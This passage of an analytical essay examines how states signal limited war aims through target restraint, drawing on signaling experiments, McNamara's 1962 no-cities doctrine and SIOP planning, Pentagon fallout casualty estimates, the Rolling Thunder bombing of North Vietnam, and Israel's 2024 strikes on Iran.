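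Target restraint fits neither type well. An attacker that spares a refinery has not tied its hands, because it can bomb the refinery the next day without penalty. It has sunk a cost of sorts, because it can't undo a week of fuel deliveries to enemy trucks, but it can prevent further losses whenever it likes. Sparing a building that cannot move is therefore mostly a signal, and the attacker gives up fairly little to send it.

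Sparing a target that will not be there tomorrow is much closer to a true sunk cost. If the attacker finds a column of missile launchers on an open road and lets it go, the launchers will have scattered into forests by morning, and the attacker will have given up an opportunity it cannot easily recover. This is also dangerous for an attacker with limited aims, since those missiles may land on its own cities. Yoder sees this danger as a general weakness of reassurance. A state that means to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it in public, but the actions that best show peaceful intentions tend to expose even a peaceful state to harm. The peaceful state therefore hesitates to take them, which makes it easier for a hostile state to pass for peaceful.

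An attacker with unlimited aims might accept the sacrifice of sparing a target even more readily than one with limited aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem in a different case, in which the United States tries to convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Both a restrained and an aggressive America would want to keep rivals from attacking first, but the aggressive one would gain more from the delay because it plans to exploit its lead later. It would therefore willingly copy any unrecoverable sacrifice that the restrained one made. The same reasoning applies to an attacker that plans to overthrow a government and needs a few more weeks to bring up its army. Sparing a refinery may keep the victim from mobilizing fully or using its last missiles, and that could be worth far more to the attacker than cutting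 off the refinery's fuel.

The attacker could try to commit itself by publicly promising not to bomb the refinery. Yoder doubts this would work well, because the attacker's own voters are unlikely to punish it for breaking a promise to the enemy. He cites experiments in which breaking an assurance drew a smaller penalty than abandoning a threat, or no penalty at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment with contrary results, so the evidence is mixed.

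An ally that can stop sending weapons can punish the attacker more severely than voters can. Its veto makes the refinery more likely to survive next week, but also makes the refinery's survival weaker evidence of what the attacker wants. News of the veto therefore helps a government decide whether to evacuate the refinery, but is almost no help in deciding whether to offer a border district in exchange for peace.

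### What the experiments found

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested in a laboratory whether people can recognize a peaceful partner from costly cooperation. The experiment randomly made each player "benign" or "hostile" and put the players in pairs. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the main round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for betraying a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player these rewards were reversed. Anyone who cooperated and was betrayed got nothing. Before the main round, each pair played a first round, with stakes ranging from one fifth to twice those of the main round, and then guessed each other's type. The 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, produced 8,046 observations.

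When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, the share was nearly 85 percent. These figures are close to the 0.56 and 0.90 in the oil example, and for the same reason, since hostile players cooperated fairly often when they gave up little by doing so and rarely when they gave up a lot. The subjects noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a cooperative move when the player had given up more to make it.

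But the benign players also grew more reluctant to cooperate as the stakes rose. Pairs of benign players did best at middling stakes, where cooperating was risky enough to signal good intentions but safe enough to try. Even then, when players began with only a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate in the main round, although both players would have earned more by cooperating. The mathematical model behind the experiment had predicted that benign players could come to trust each other however suspicious they were at the start.

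A government whose airfields are under attack presumably starts with less trust than the students in the Indiana experiment did, so the experiment may well understate the difficulty. It also tested cooperation in a game with stakes of a dollar or two, not the sparing of targets.

Small gestures may have no effect. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments on sunk costs, tied hands, installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs are those a state commits itself to paying in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are those a state pays now and can partly recover by keeping its word. With the first three, participants found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. With reducible costs, credibility rose at each increase in cost. Quek's examples are mostly threats,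 so the result may not carry over to restraint, but it suggests that sparing a minor depot does little to convince an opponent that the attacker's aims are limited.

The receiver's politics also affect how a signal is interpreted. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals polarized opinion. Sparing a refinery might likewise persuade only those ministers in the attacked country who already wanted to negotiate.

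### Damage is easier to see than restraint

The unmoved ministers may be reasonable. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that people fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, and that it is often sensible to do so. He compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close up and a basketball far away can make the same pattern on the retina, and the viewer can't tell them apart without other clues. The evidence on a state's intentions, he wrote, "almost always permits several interpretations." A minister who expects conquest will see a spared refinery as a prize the enemy is saving for itself, and at the time he may have as much evidence for his view as the colleague who disagrees.

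Restraint is also harder to notice than damage. Ministers hear about a bombed airfield within minutes, but to recognize that a refinery was spared, someone has to list what the enemy could have hit and check what was left alone. The people able to do this are busy dealing with the airfield. Psychologists have also found that bad events weigh more heavily than good ones in attention, memory and judgment, so even a minister who had the list would probably give the spared targets too little weight.

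The attacker has the opposite problem, because its planners wrote the target list. They remember overruling a general who wanted to strike the refinery, so sparing it seems to them an obvious gesture. Elizabeth Newton, a psychology student at Stanford, demonstrated a similar error in 1990. She asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would name the tune. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to name about half the songs, but listeners named only 3 of 120.

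An attacker that suspects its restraint has gone unnoticed can point it out, for example by flying bombers low over a refinery it has spared and dropping nothing. The flight would show that the attacker could have hit the refinery. But it would also look like a warning that the refinery is next, and ministers who had never thought about the refinery might conclude that the enemy was sparing it only to use as leverage.

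## Sparing cities to limit a nuclear war

In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, announced that in a nuclear war American forces would spare the enemy's cities but keep enough weapons to destroy them later, giving the enemy a reason to spare American cities. The announcement meant that the enemy would not have to guess why its cities had been spared. This "no-cities" doctrine is the clearest case of a hostage target, one left undamaged as leverage, but critics found serious problems with it almost immediately.

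### Giving the president a choice

The first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, SIOP-62 (Single Integrated Operational Plan), was written in 1960 and left little room for restraint. William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst who later advised McNamara, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996) that it effectively had two options, going first and going second. Either way, the air force's Strategic Air Command would have dropped everything it could on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The plan also listed 16 variations (Burr, 2007, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*), but these depended on how much warning time the forces had, and none let a president spare the cities.

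Kaufmann wanted to change that. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he built on an idea of the strategist Bernard Brodie, his former teacher, and briefed McNamara on it in February 1961. The analysts' standard estimate was that a Soviet attack would kill about 100 million Americans if it included cities, and about 10 million if it avoided them and Americans had some civil defense.

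Kaufmann was also thinking of the European allies, who increasingly doubted that a president would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. He hoped that a less horrifying option would be easier to order and therefore more believable. He later thought that although the prospect of "only" ten million dead sounded better, it had not made the threat much more credible.

McNamara presented the no-cities doctrine to NATO ministers at a secret session in Athens on May 5, 1962, and made it public the next month in a commencement address at the University of Michigan. McNamara (1962) told the graduates in *The No-Cities Doctrine* that the main military objective should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population."

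A new war plan, SIOP-63, took effect that August. According to Burr, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planners three tasks. One was to destroy nuclear forces outside urban and industrial areas, and another was to destroy other military forces outside those areas. The third covered the cities, along with the military forces and government control centers inside them. The planners turned these tasks into five attack options, two for a preemptive strike and three for use after warning of a Soviet attack. The Joint Chiefs also wanted a reserve force that could strike after the first exchange.

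### How the bargain was supposed to work

Suppose the Soviet Union attacks Western Europe with nuclear weapons, and the United States replies by striking Soviet missile sites and bomber bases but spares Moscow and Leningrad. The United States still has dozens of missiles at sea in Polaris submarines, which the Soviet navy cannot find. If Soviet leaders fire their remaining weapons at New York and Chicago, they will lose their own cities within hours, but they may keep them if they fire at American bases or stop. McNamara called this the "strongest imaginable incentive" to leave American cities alone.

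The threat works only while the cities are intact. An American president who destroyed Moscow on the first day would have nothing left to threaten there, and Soviet leaders would have less reason to hold back. The threat must also come with the assurance Schelling described, in this case that Moscow would survive if Soviet leaders held back.

McNamara spent much of the Ann Arbor speech arguing against small national nuclear forces, at a time when France was building one. He warned that a country with only a few weapons would in effect be committing suicide if it fired them at Soviet cities. Such an attack would also have ruined the American plan to spare those cities, because Soviet leaders who had just lost Moscow to a French bomb would have had little reason to care that the Americans were holding back. McNamara therefore wanted all the alliance's nuclear weapons under central control.

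The Soviet Union had the same leverage. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned at a congressional hearing in 1976 that Moscow might attack American forces first and then hold the American population hostage to deter a reply. His testimony was published in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976).

### Sparing cities while disarming the enemy

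A president who wanted to destroy the Soviet state would also have started with its missiles, because the Soviets could use them to retaliate, and could have left the cities for the next day. Sparing the cities in the first hours was therefore weak evidence of limited aims. McNamara himself had spoken of a campaign against "all of the enemy's vital nuclear capabilities," which Clausewitz would have considered an unlimited aim.

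The bargain also depended on Soviet leaders having some weapons left, since only these protected their own cities. Destroying Soviet missile bases therefore weakened their reason to wait. In 1962 they had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States. A general who is losing such a small force by the hour has a strong motive to fire the rest, and a few inaccurate missiles are more useful against cities than against bases. The more thoroughly an attacker destroys the enemy's weapons, the less reason the enemy has to believe that the attacker's aims are limited.

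Soviet officers feared a disarming attack. Burr reports that former Soviet generals and defense officials, interviewed years later, said they had consistently expected an American first strike in a crisis and had long thought they needed a preemptive option of their own. Their fear was reasonable, because American war plans consistently included a preemptive option.

Defenders of limited strikes replied that neither side could disarm the other. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told senators in March 1974 that there was "just no possibility" of either side having high confidence in a disarming first strike. Submarines at sea and bombers in the air would survive. If so, a strike on missile silos could not be the first step toward overthrowing the enemy, and a calm enemy would know it.

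In *Limited Nuclear War*, Drell and von Hippel (1976) accepted that neither side could disarm the other but doubted that the enemy would stay calm. They noted that the Soviet Union kept about 75 percent of its deterrent force in land-based missiles, compared with 25 percent for the United States, so a threat to silos was much more alarming in Moscow than in Washington. They asked why a president who wanted a small response could not strike an air base, a naval base or a storage depot instead. I think this is a good answer to the paradox, because nobody could mistake the loss of one depot for the start of a disarming attack. But it gives up most of what McNamara had hoped for, since it would do almost nothing to reduce the number of weapons aimed at American cities.

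### How many people a strike on silos would kill

Many military targets are close to cities. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress, estimated that an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects alone. An attack on the submarine support base near Charleston, South Carolina, would endanger more than 200,000. A government can spare cities by striking only remote targets, as the first two tasks of SIOP-63 required. It can also move its own bases away from cities, and it could site data centers away from them too.

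Most American missile silos were in thinly populated areas, so they offered the best case for a limited nuclear strike. Schlesinger relied on this case in 1974 when he asked for options "other than suicide or surrender," as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* quotes him. In his March testimony he suggested that a Soviet strike on American forces might kill "hundreds of thousands" of civilians, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case asked how the Pentagon got that figure. In September Schlesinger gave a computer estimate of 800,000 deaths.

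An expert panel that included Drell reviewed the estimate for Congress and reported in February 1975 that it was much too low. The panel also objected that the imagined attack was not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible, so its death toll was a poor guide to the toll of an attack a Soviet general might order. The Pentagon recalculated the deaths and published new figures in July.

| Date of estimate | Imagined Soviet attack | Deaths | Missile silos destroyed |
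|---|---|---|---|
| September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 silos | 800,000 | No figure reported |
| July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million | 42 percent |
| July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million | 80 percent |
| July 1975 | Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, plus 46 bomber bases and two submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57 percent |

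Most of the deaths from an attack on the silos would come from fallout. A warhead that explodes near the ground vaporizes or melts thousands of tons of soil and rock, which mix with radioactive material, rise about eight miles and come down over hundreds of miles. Drell and von Hippel calculated the fallout pattern for Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, assuming two 1-megaton surface bursts on each of its 150 silos. With a wind of 20 miles per hour, the area where fallout would kill people indoors would reach the border of Illinois and Indiana. With a wind of 60 miles per hour, it would reach Virginia.

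The totals were very sensitive to the assumptions. In the Pentagon's calculations, typical March winds produced three times as many casualties as June winds, and surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts. The September estimate assumed that people would make good use of extensive civil defense. The Pentagon's model sent about 60 percent of Americans to the best shelter in their area and kept everyone under cover for 30 days. Halving the shelters' protection raised deaths by more than half. For July, the analysts cut this protection by a quarter, assumed March winds, and put two warheads on each silo. The increase from 800,000 to between 5.6 and 18.3 million reflects both the heavier attacks and the less optimistic assumptions. None of the figures included later cancers or the effects of a breakdown in food supplies and medical care.

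Drell and von Hippel concluded that any strike with relatively few casualties would be militarily insignificant, and that the heaviest strike would still leave more than 200 American missiles in their silos. A militarily insignificant strike might be useful as a signal. But even 800,000 deaths would be about twice the number of Americans who died in the Second World War, and correspondent inference theory predicts that the public would think the enemy was trying to destroy the country, whatever its targets were.

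At least at first, the government might see more clearly than the public that the attack was limited. Within an hour it could know that the warheads had fallen on silos and that Chicago had not been hit. Many of the deaths from fallout would come weeks later. The restraint would be most visible on the first day, and any government that wanted to respond to it would have to do so before the death toll made that politically impossible.

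### Finding someone to bargain with

Soviet leaders publicly rejected the no-cities rule within weeks of the Ann Arbor speech. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, accused McNamara of trying to legalize nuclear war. Soviet military writers described a nuclear war that would begin with simultaneous strikes on forces, industry and government centers. Even the American officers who wrote SIOP-63 were skeptical. According to Burr, their own history noted that no one could know whether the Soviet Union would accept McNamara's reasoning and plan accordingly.

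A refusal in peacetime is fairly weak evidence of what a government would do in war. Khrushchev had a reason to reject the rule of sparing cities even if he meant to follow it, because agreeing would have made an American nuclear strike in defense of Europe look less suicidal and therefore more likely. In 1976 Nitze said he could well imagine Soviet leaders striking military targets and sparing cities at first, if they thought war was unavoidable. The Korean War showed that tacit bargaining doesn't need prior agreement, but each side there had months to learn the other's limits, and a nuclear exchange might be over in a day.

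Both governments would also have to survive and stay in control of their forces. The SIOP-63 planners thought American communications so vulnerable that central control would probably be badly degraded or destroyed. Officers in the field, who had advance authority to launch in those circumstances, would then have had to improvise with whatever weapons remained. Sparing Moscow would help the Soviet government keep control, because the people who could order a halt were there, along with millions of hostages. Submarines could wait for orders longer than bombers or missiles in silos. But neither sparing Moscow nor relying on submarines would protect Washington, and a president could not make the Soviet Union spare it.

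### Why McNamara changed course

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech* (2011) says that the Ann Arbor address caused a furor and that McNamara soon played the idea down. One reason was that a strike on Soviet forces would save fewer American lives as the Soviet Union put more missiles in silos and submarines. In September 1963, General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy that the United States could not prevent unacceptable damage in a nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

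Cost was another reason to move away from counterforce. The list of enemy weapons to target grew whenever the enemy built more, which gave the air force a standing argument for more missiles. The number of large Soviet cities hardly changed, so McNamara could decide how many warheads had to survive a surprise attack to destroy Soviet society, and refuse requests for more. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he called the ability to do this an "assured-destruction capability" and said it had to be both real and believable.

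Assured destruction still used cities as hostages, but it was mainly a standard for deciding how many weapons were enough. It did not require a president to strike cities first. In 1973 the strategist Fred Iklé complained that American doctrine called for an instant, massive strike on civilians. According to the Congressional Record, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied that Iklé greatly overstated the doctrine's rigidity, and that no technology or strategy could end the "mutual hostage relationship" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

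American war plans changed much less than McNamara's speeches did. SIOP-63 shaped planning until the mid-1970s and kept its preemptive options. It also kept the requirement to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. A Soviet analyst who followed only the speeches would have concluded that McNamara had moved from sparing cities to threatening them, although the plan had included both all along. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, which became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

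American policy has since gone back to emphasizing military targets, but on different grounds. The Pentagon's 2013 report on nuclear employment strategy called for significant counterforce capabilities, rejected a countervalue strategy, and said that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment on civilians. Both documents base that commitment on the law of war, so unlike McNamara's promise, it does not depend on what the enemy does. McNamara also backed his promise with a threat to destroy the enemy's society, which would contradict current policy. The commitment does not cover military and command targets inside cities, however, and Moscow has many of them, including the Russian defense ministry.

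## Rolling Thunder: a target list that grew step by step

Almost three years after his Ann Arbor speech, McNamara met American generals and diplomats in Honolulu to discuss the bombing of North Vietnam. They agreed on April 20, 1965 not to "kill the hostage" by destroying the valuable targets around Hanoi. The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, had begun seven weeks earlier with raids on an ammunition depot and a naval base in the far south of the country. Planners intended it to move north in stages, so that North Vietnam's leaders could see from each week's targets what they would lose next.

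The United States wanted North Vietnam's leaders to stop supporting the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas who were close to toppling South Vietnam's government. According to the Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, part of a secret Defense Department history leaked in 1971, most civilian officials thought the prospect of more bombing mattered at least as much as the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that only a very heavy attack would put real pressure on Hanoi, and were confident it would work. The civilians preferred a gentler campaign but expected less from it, and in one assessment they gave it "some faint hope" of improving the situation.

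This plan owed something to Schelling, who advised Assistant Secretary of Defense John McNaughton on the war and on Rolling Thunder in particular, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. The planners assumed that Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, was a rational man who prized his country's few factories and would abandon the Viet Cong to save them, according to Clodfelter's *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy* (2015).

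### Ninety-four targets

The Joint Chiefs had sent McNamara a list of 94 targets in August 1964, which Kamps (2001) published in *The JCS 94-Target List*. Fifty-three of the targets were military installations and ports, 12 were bridges and rail yards, 12 were stretches of road or railway, and nine were airfields. Only eight were industrial: three power plants, three chemical or fertilizer plants, a steelworks and a machine-tool factory. Kamps showed that historians had been mostly wrong to describe the list as a plan to bomb North Vietnam's industry as the Allies had bombed Germany's.

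The Chiefs wanted to hit everything on the list in 13 weeks. They would have spent three weeks on roads and military sites south of the 20th parallel, six on the rail links to China, two on mining the ports and destroying supply centers around Hanoi and Haiphong, the main port, and the last two on industry. So both the generals and the civilians planned to hit the factories last, and they disagreed mainly about how much time to give North Vietnam first. Johnson chose the slower course. He refused to approve several weeks of strikes in advance and kept personal control over individual targets.

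### Three years of steps

The new targets and limits came in roughly this order, with most of the dates from the Pentagon Papers' *Air War in the North*.

| Date | New targets or limits |
|---|---|
| March 1965 | Ammunition depot and naval base in the far south |
| April 1965 | Roads, railways and bridges, mostly south of the 20th parallel |
| June 1966 | Fuel storage at Hanoi and Haiphong |
| December 1966 | Heavy raids on Hanoi, followed by tighter limits around the city |
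| March 1967 | Thai Nguyen iron and steel works |
| April 1967 | Haiphong's two power plants and two fighter airfields |
| May 1967 | The power plant in central Hanoi |
| August 1967 | Rail targets close to the Chinese border |
| April 1968 | No bombing north of the 20th parallel |
| November 1968 | No bombing of North Vietnam |

For most of the campaign, pilots needed special permission to attack around Hanoi and Haiphong or in a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along the Chinese border. The CIA reported in early 1966 that these limits had protected almost 80 percent of the country's modern industry and 75 percent of its population. After the raids on Hanoi in December 1966 drew worldwide criticism for damage to civilian areas, Washington set a circle of 10 nautical miles around the city and a similar one around Haiphong, and only the president could authorize an attack inside them.

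North Vietnam had no oil fields or refineries, and 13 sites held 97 percent of its fuel storage capacity, so its fuel supply looked like an ideal target. The raids that began on June 29, 1966 reportedly destroyed 70 percent of the bulk storage within a month. But tankers anchored offshore and unloaded onto barges, and more fuel arrived in drums that workers scattered around the countryside. By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the raids had caused no fuel shortage. McNamara never recommended another major escalation of the bombing.

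Johnson also stopped the bombing several times to see whether Hanoi would respond. The first pause lasted from May 13 to May 18, 1965. The State Department sent a note demanding an end to attacks on South Vietnam, and the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow returned it, apparently unopened. Hanoi called the pause "a worn out trick of deceit and threat". The pause did carry a threat, since Johnson had said it would clear a path either to peace or to more military action. Another pause began on December 24, 1965, and lasted 37 days. In February 1967, during a truce for the lunar new year, Johnson wrote to Ho to ask what North Vietnam would do in return for a halt. Ho answered that the bombing had to stop unconditionally before any talks.

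Clodfelter estimates that Rolling Thunder and the campaigns of 1972 dropped a total of a million tons of bombs. Estimates for Rolling Thunder alone range from about 640,000 tons to more than 860,000. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, American officials estimated that the raids killed about 52,000 civilians. By January 1969 they valued the damage to North Vietnam's economy and military facilities at $770 million, while its allies had sent it $3 billion in aid.

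### Beijing and Moscow

American officials remembered that China had entered the Korean War in October 1950. On February 24, 1965, before the first Rolling Thunder raid, American diplomats in Warsaw told their Chinese counterparts that the United States would defend itself and South Vietnam but had no aggressive intentions toward North Vietnam. The bombing limits were meant to support this message. According to *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history, fear of Chinese intervention also kept the heavy B-52 bombers to a very limited role over the North for much of the war.

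China sent a similar message back. On April 2, 1965, Premier Zhou Enlai met Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was about to visit the United States. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou said that China would not start a war with the United States but would resist to the end if the Americans extended the war to China. Six weeks later, according to the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), he told two Viet Cong representatives what he had asked Ayub to pass on, and cited China's ten years of talks with the Americans about Taiwan as proof of its restraint. Johnson postponed Ayub's visit, and China repeated the warning through a British diplomat.

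By Chinese accounts, about 320,000 Chinese soldiers served in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969. They repaired railways and fired at American aircraft, but they never fought American ground troops, as Washington had feared they would. Neither Beijing nor Washington said much about them publicly, much as both sides had kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments had reached a tacit understanding, mostly through subtle public signals, to limit their involvement.

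It is harder to say how much the bombing limits helped deter China. *Washington Deterred* argues that circumstances unlike those of 1950 discouraged China from intervening. The United States also never sent an army into North Vietnam, whereas an American army's advance toward the Yalu had drawn China into Korea. In August 1967, Johnson allowed raids on railway targets within about ten miles of the Chinese border, well inside the protected strip, and China did not widen its role. The strip's exact width therefore probably mattered less to Beijing than the absence of an invasion.

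Washington's signals to the Soviet Union failed from the start. In early February 1965, it canceled a naval patrol off North Vietnam because the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was about to visit Hanoi and American officials hoped he would urge restraint. While he was there, the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku in South Vietnam, and Johnson bombed the North within hours. By the end of the visit, the Soviet Union had deepened its commitment to Hanoi. In April the Joint Chiefs learned that the first site for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles was under construction near Hanoi. They asked to bomb it before it was ready, but Washington did not act on the request.

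Johnson was more consistent about Haiphong's harbor, where Soviet ships unloaded. In February 1967 the American ambassador in Moscow warned that the Soviet government would react extremely badly if the United States mined the harbor, and Johnson never did. He avoided a clash with the Soviet navy but left open the route by which most of North Vietnam's imports arrived.

Because the United States spared the harbor to avoid a clash with Moscow, the threat to bomb it later gave Washington little leverage over Hanoi. North Vietnam's leaders knew that the ships there were Soviet, and McNamara told Congress in August 1965 that attacks on fuel, airfields or the Hanoi and Haiphong areas risked a wider war. If fear of the Soviet Union and China was holding Johnson back, Hanoi had reason to think that the harbor would be safe even if North Vietnam kept fighting. As with the ally's veto in the refinery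 example, Hanoi had another explanation for the restraint.

### What Hanoi understood

North Vietnam's leaders seem to have understood well which targets would come next. They moved people out of the cities, dispersed barracks and depots, and built bypass roads around bridges that the Americans were likely to hit. Kamps notes that the limits on bombing power stations, mostly in force until early 1967, gave them two and a half years to buy small generators and spread them around the country. Bui Tin, a former colonel on the North Vietnamese general staff, said in a 1995 interview that the bombing grew "in slow stages" and "didn't worry us". He had broken with the government by then, so his account is not official, but it fits what the government did.

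Hanoi's leaders had little reason to give in, however. The United States was offering to leave the North Vietnamese state intact, so its aims toward that state were limited in Clausewitz's sense. But Ho and his colleagues had fought for three decades for a single independent Vietnam and thought of South Vietnam as the southern half of their own country. The Pentagon Papers describe the American terms as tantamount to a demand for surrender. If Hanoi believed the American assurances, it could also conclude that its government would survive a refusal. The assurances were useful for keeping China out of the war, but they made the threat to Hanoi less frightening.

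In February 1965, American intelligence agencies predicted that sustained bombing would probably lead Hanoi to seek a respite. But by April, CIA director John McCone thought that the raids had hardened Hanoi's attitude and that time was on North Vietnam's side, as Time's *Pentagon Papers* quotes him.

### Too slow, aimed at the wrong things, or garbled

Many air commanders blamed the gradual approach. North Vietnam had 1,400 anti-aircraft guns and no missile sites in September 1964. By October 1968 it had 7,500 guns and 200 missile sites, and the Americans had lost more than 900 aircraft. The foreword to *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), an official Air Force history, says that the service had never operated "with so many restraints and to so little effect." Kamps argues that the Chiefs' 13-week plan might have saved South Vietnam if combined with mining the ports and sending troops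 to block the Ho Chi Minh trail, the supply route through Laos.

Pape (1996) offers a different explanation in *Bombing to Win*, based on more than thirty air campaigns. He argues that bombing can coerce an enemy when it threatens the enemy's military strategy, but that attacking its economy, people or leaders rarely works. Guerrillas need few outside supplies and can choose when to fight, so in his view bombing the North could do little to stop them, however quickly it escalated.

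In *When Governments Collide*, Thies writes that American officials believed "restrained but rising pressures" would wear down Hanoi's will. He doubts that a large bureaucracy can coordinate bombing and diplomacy closely enough to send a clear signal. There are many examples of this difficulty. A near coup in Saigon and then bad weather delayed the first raid by ten days. Weather postponed the fuel raids in June 1966, and a press leak then led Washington to cancel the order for several days. In December 1966 American aircraft bombed Hanoi just as secret contacts through Polish diplomats seemed promising. Washington had approved some of these targets weeks earlier, but Hanoi could hardly have been expected to know that.

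The two governments may have missed a chance to talk because of these mishaps, but the mishaps do not explain why three years of bombing failed to change Hanoi's policy. Hanoi understood the threat, so it prepared for strikes on the next targets. The demand was also clear, since Washington repeated it for years and Hanoi rejected it each time.

Choosing between the commanders and Pape is harder, because Johnson never tried the Chiefs' plan. Some of the best evidence comes from JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon. Their August 1966 study found no sign that the bombing had affected Hanoi's will. The scientists thought that the fighting in the South and Soviet and Chinese help mattered more, and that attacking a society directly tends to rally people behind their government. A second JASON study, in December 1967, found that North Vietnam was militarily stronger than before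 the bombing, and that its allies' aid was worth more than four times the damage.

The commanders can fairly reply that these studies judged the gradual campaign, not the one they wanted. But North Vietnam's small supply needs weaken that reply. In early 1969 the CIA and the Defense Secretary's office estimated that communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads of supplies a day from outside. They believed land routes could carry enough to keep the war going even if the United States closed the ports and bombed without limits. The Joint Chiefs and the American command in Saigon argued that closing the ports and attacking the land routes hard would have cut off the supplies needed to continue the war. Kamps adds that North Vietnam was already sending regular army units south by late 1964, so the war was never purely a guerrilla war. But even regular battalions that mostly avoided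 large battles could get by on fairly little. Bui Tin, whose interview the commanders' defenders often cite, thought the Americans could have won by cutting the trail in Laos, which would have required ground troops.

Both sides also cite the events of 1972 as evidence. That spring, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. President Nixon mined Haiphong's harbor and bombed the North heavily from May to October, and in December he sent B-52s against Hanoi and Haiphong. The two governments signed a peace agreement in January 1973. Air commanders concluded that heavy bombing without Johnson's limits would have worked in 1965. Pape argues that an army with tanks needs large amounts of fuel and ammunition, so for the first time the bombing threatened something Hanoi's strategy depended on. The Senate study, published in October 1972 before the outcome was known, suggested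 that the mining and bombing might considerably reduce North Vietnam's ability to fight that kind of war.

Too much had changed by 1972 for the comparison to prove either side right. When Nixon announced the mining on May 8, he had already visited Beijing and was due in Moscow later that month, so he had less reason than Johnson to fear that it would widen the war. He was also asking for less, because Washington no longer insisted that North Vietnamese troops leave the South. The agreement let them stay, and North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975.

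## Israel's strikes on Iran in April and October 2024

Israel attacked Iran twice in 2024 and both times spared its nuclear plants and oil industry, so Iran's leaders had to work out why. The United States, which helps defend Israel against missiles, was pressing Israel to hold back. When President Johnson spared Haiphong's harbor, North Vietnam's leaders could see that he did so out of fear of the Soviet Union.

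### One radar near Isfahan

Israel and Iran had fought for decades through sabotage, assassination and allied militias. On April 1, 2024, an Israeli airstrike on an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus killed three generals and four other officers of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran replied on the night of April 13 with its first open attack on Israel from its own soil. It launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*. Israel and its partners, mainly the United States, intercepted 99 percent of them. President Joe Biden told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win" and said the United States would not support an attack on Iran.

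Israel struck back near the city of Isfahan on April 19 and probably destroyed only one radar. It belonged to a Russian-made S-300, Iran's best air-defense system.

*Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran*, from the Washington research center CSIS, explains how a strike that did so little damage could pose a serious threat. Iran kept its S-300s at its most important sites. The one Israel hit was about 100 kilometers south of Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, and 20 kilometers north of a nuclear research center. If Israel could hit the radar protecting these sites, Iranian leaders had to assume it could hit the sites too.

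The type of radar also mattered. Israel hit one that guides missiles to their targets and has a shorter range than the radars that search for distant aircraft. Without it the battery could not shoot, but Iran could still detect an incoming attack. If Israel had disabled the search radars, Iranian commanders might have expected a wave of bombers and fired their missiles before losing them.

Israel also made the strike easy to deny. It had probably used small drones in earlier attacks on Iranian military sites. This strike looked similar from the ground, although the weapon was apparently a missile fired from outside Iran. Israeli officials were under a gag order and mostly kept quiet. Some Iranian officials blamed "infiltrators", and the foreign minister compared the weapons to children's toys. Satellite photos taken three days later showed burn marks around where the radar had stood, according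 to ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan*. Iran had apparently parked another radar there within a day. CSIS's analysts could not tell whether it was a working replacement or a different model that only made the site look undamaged.

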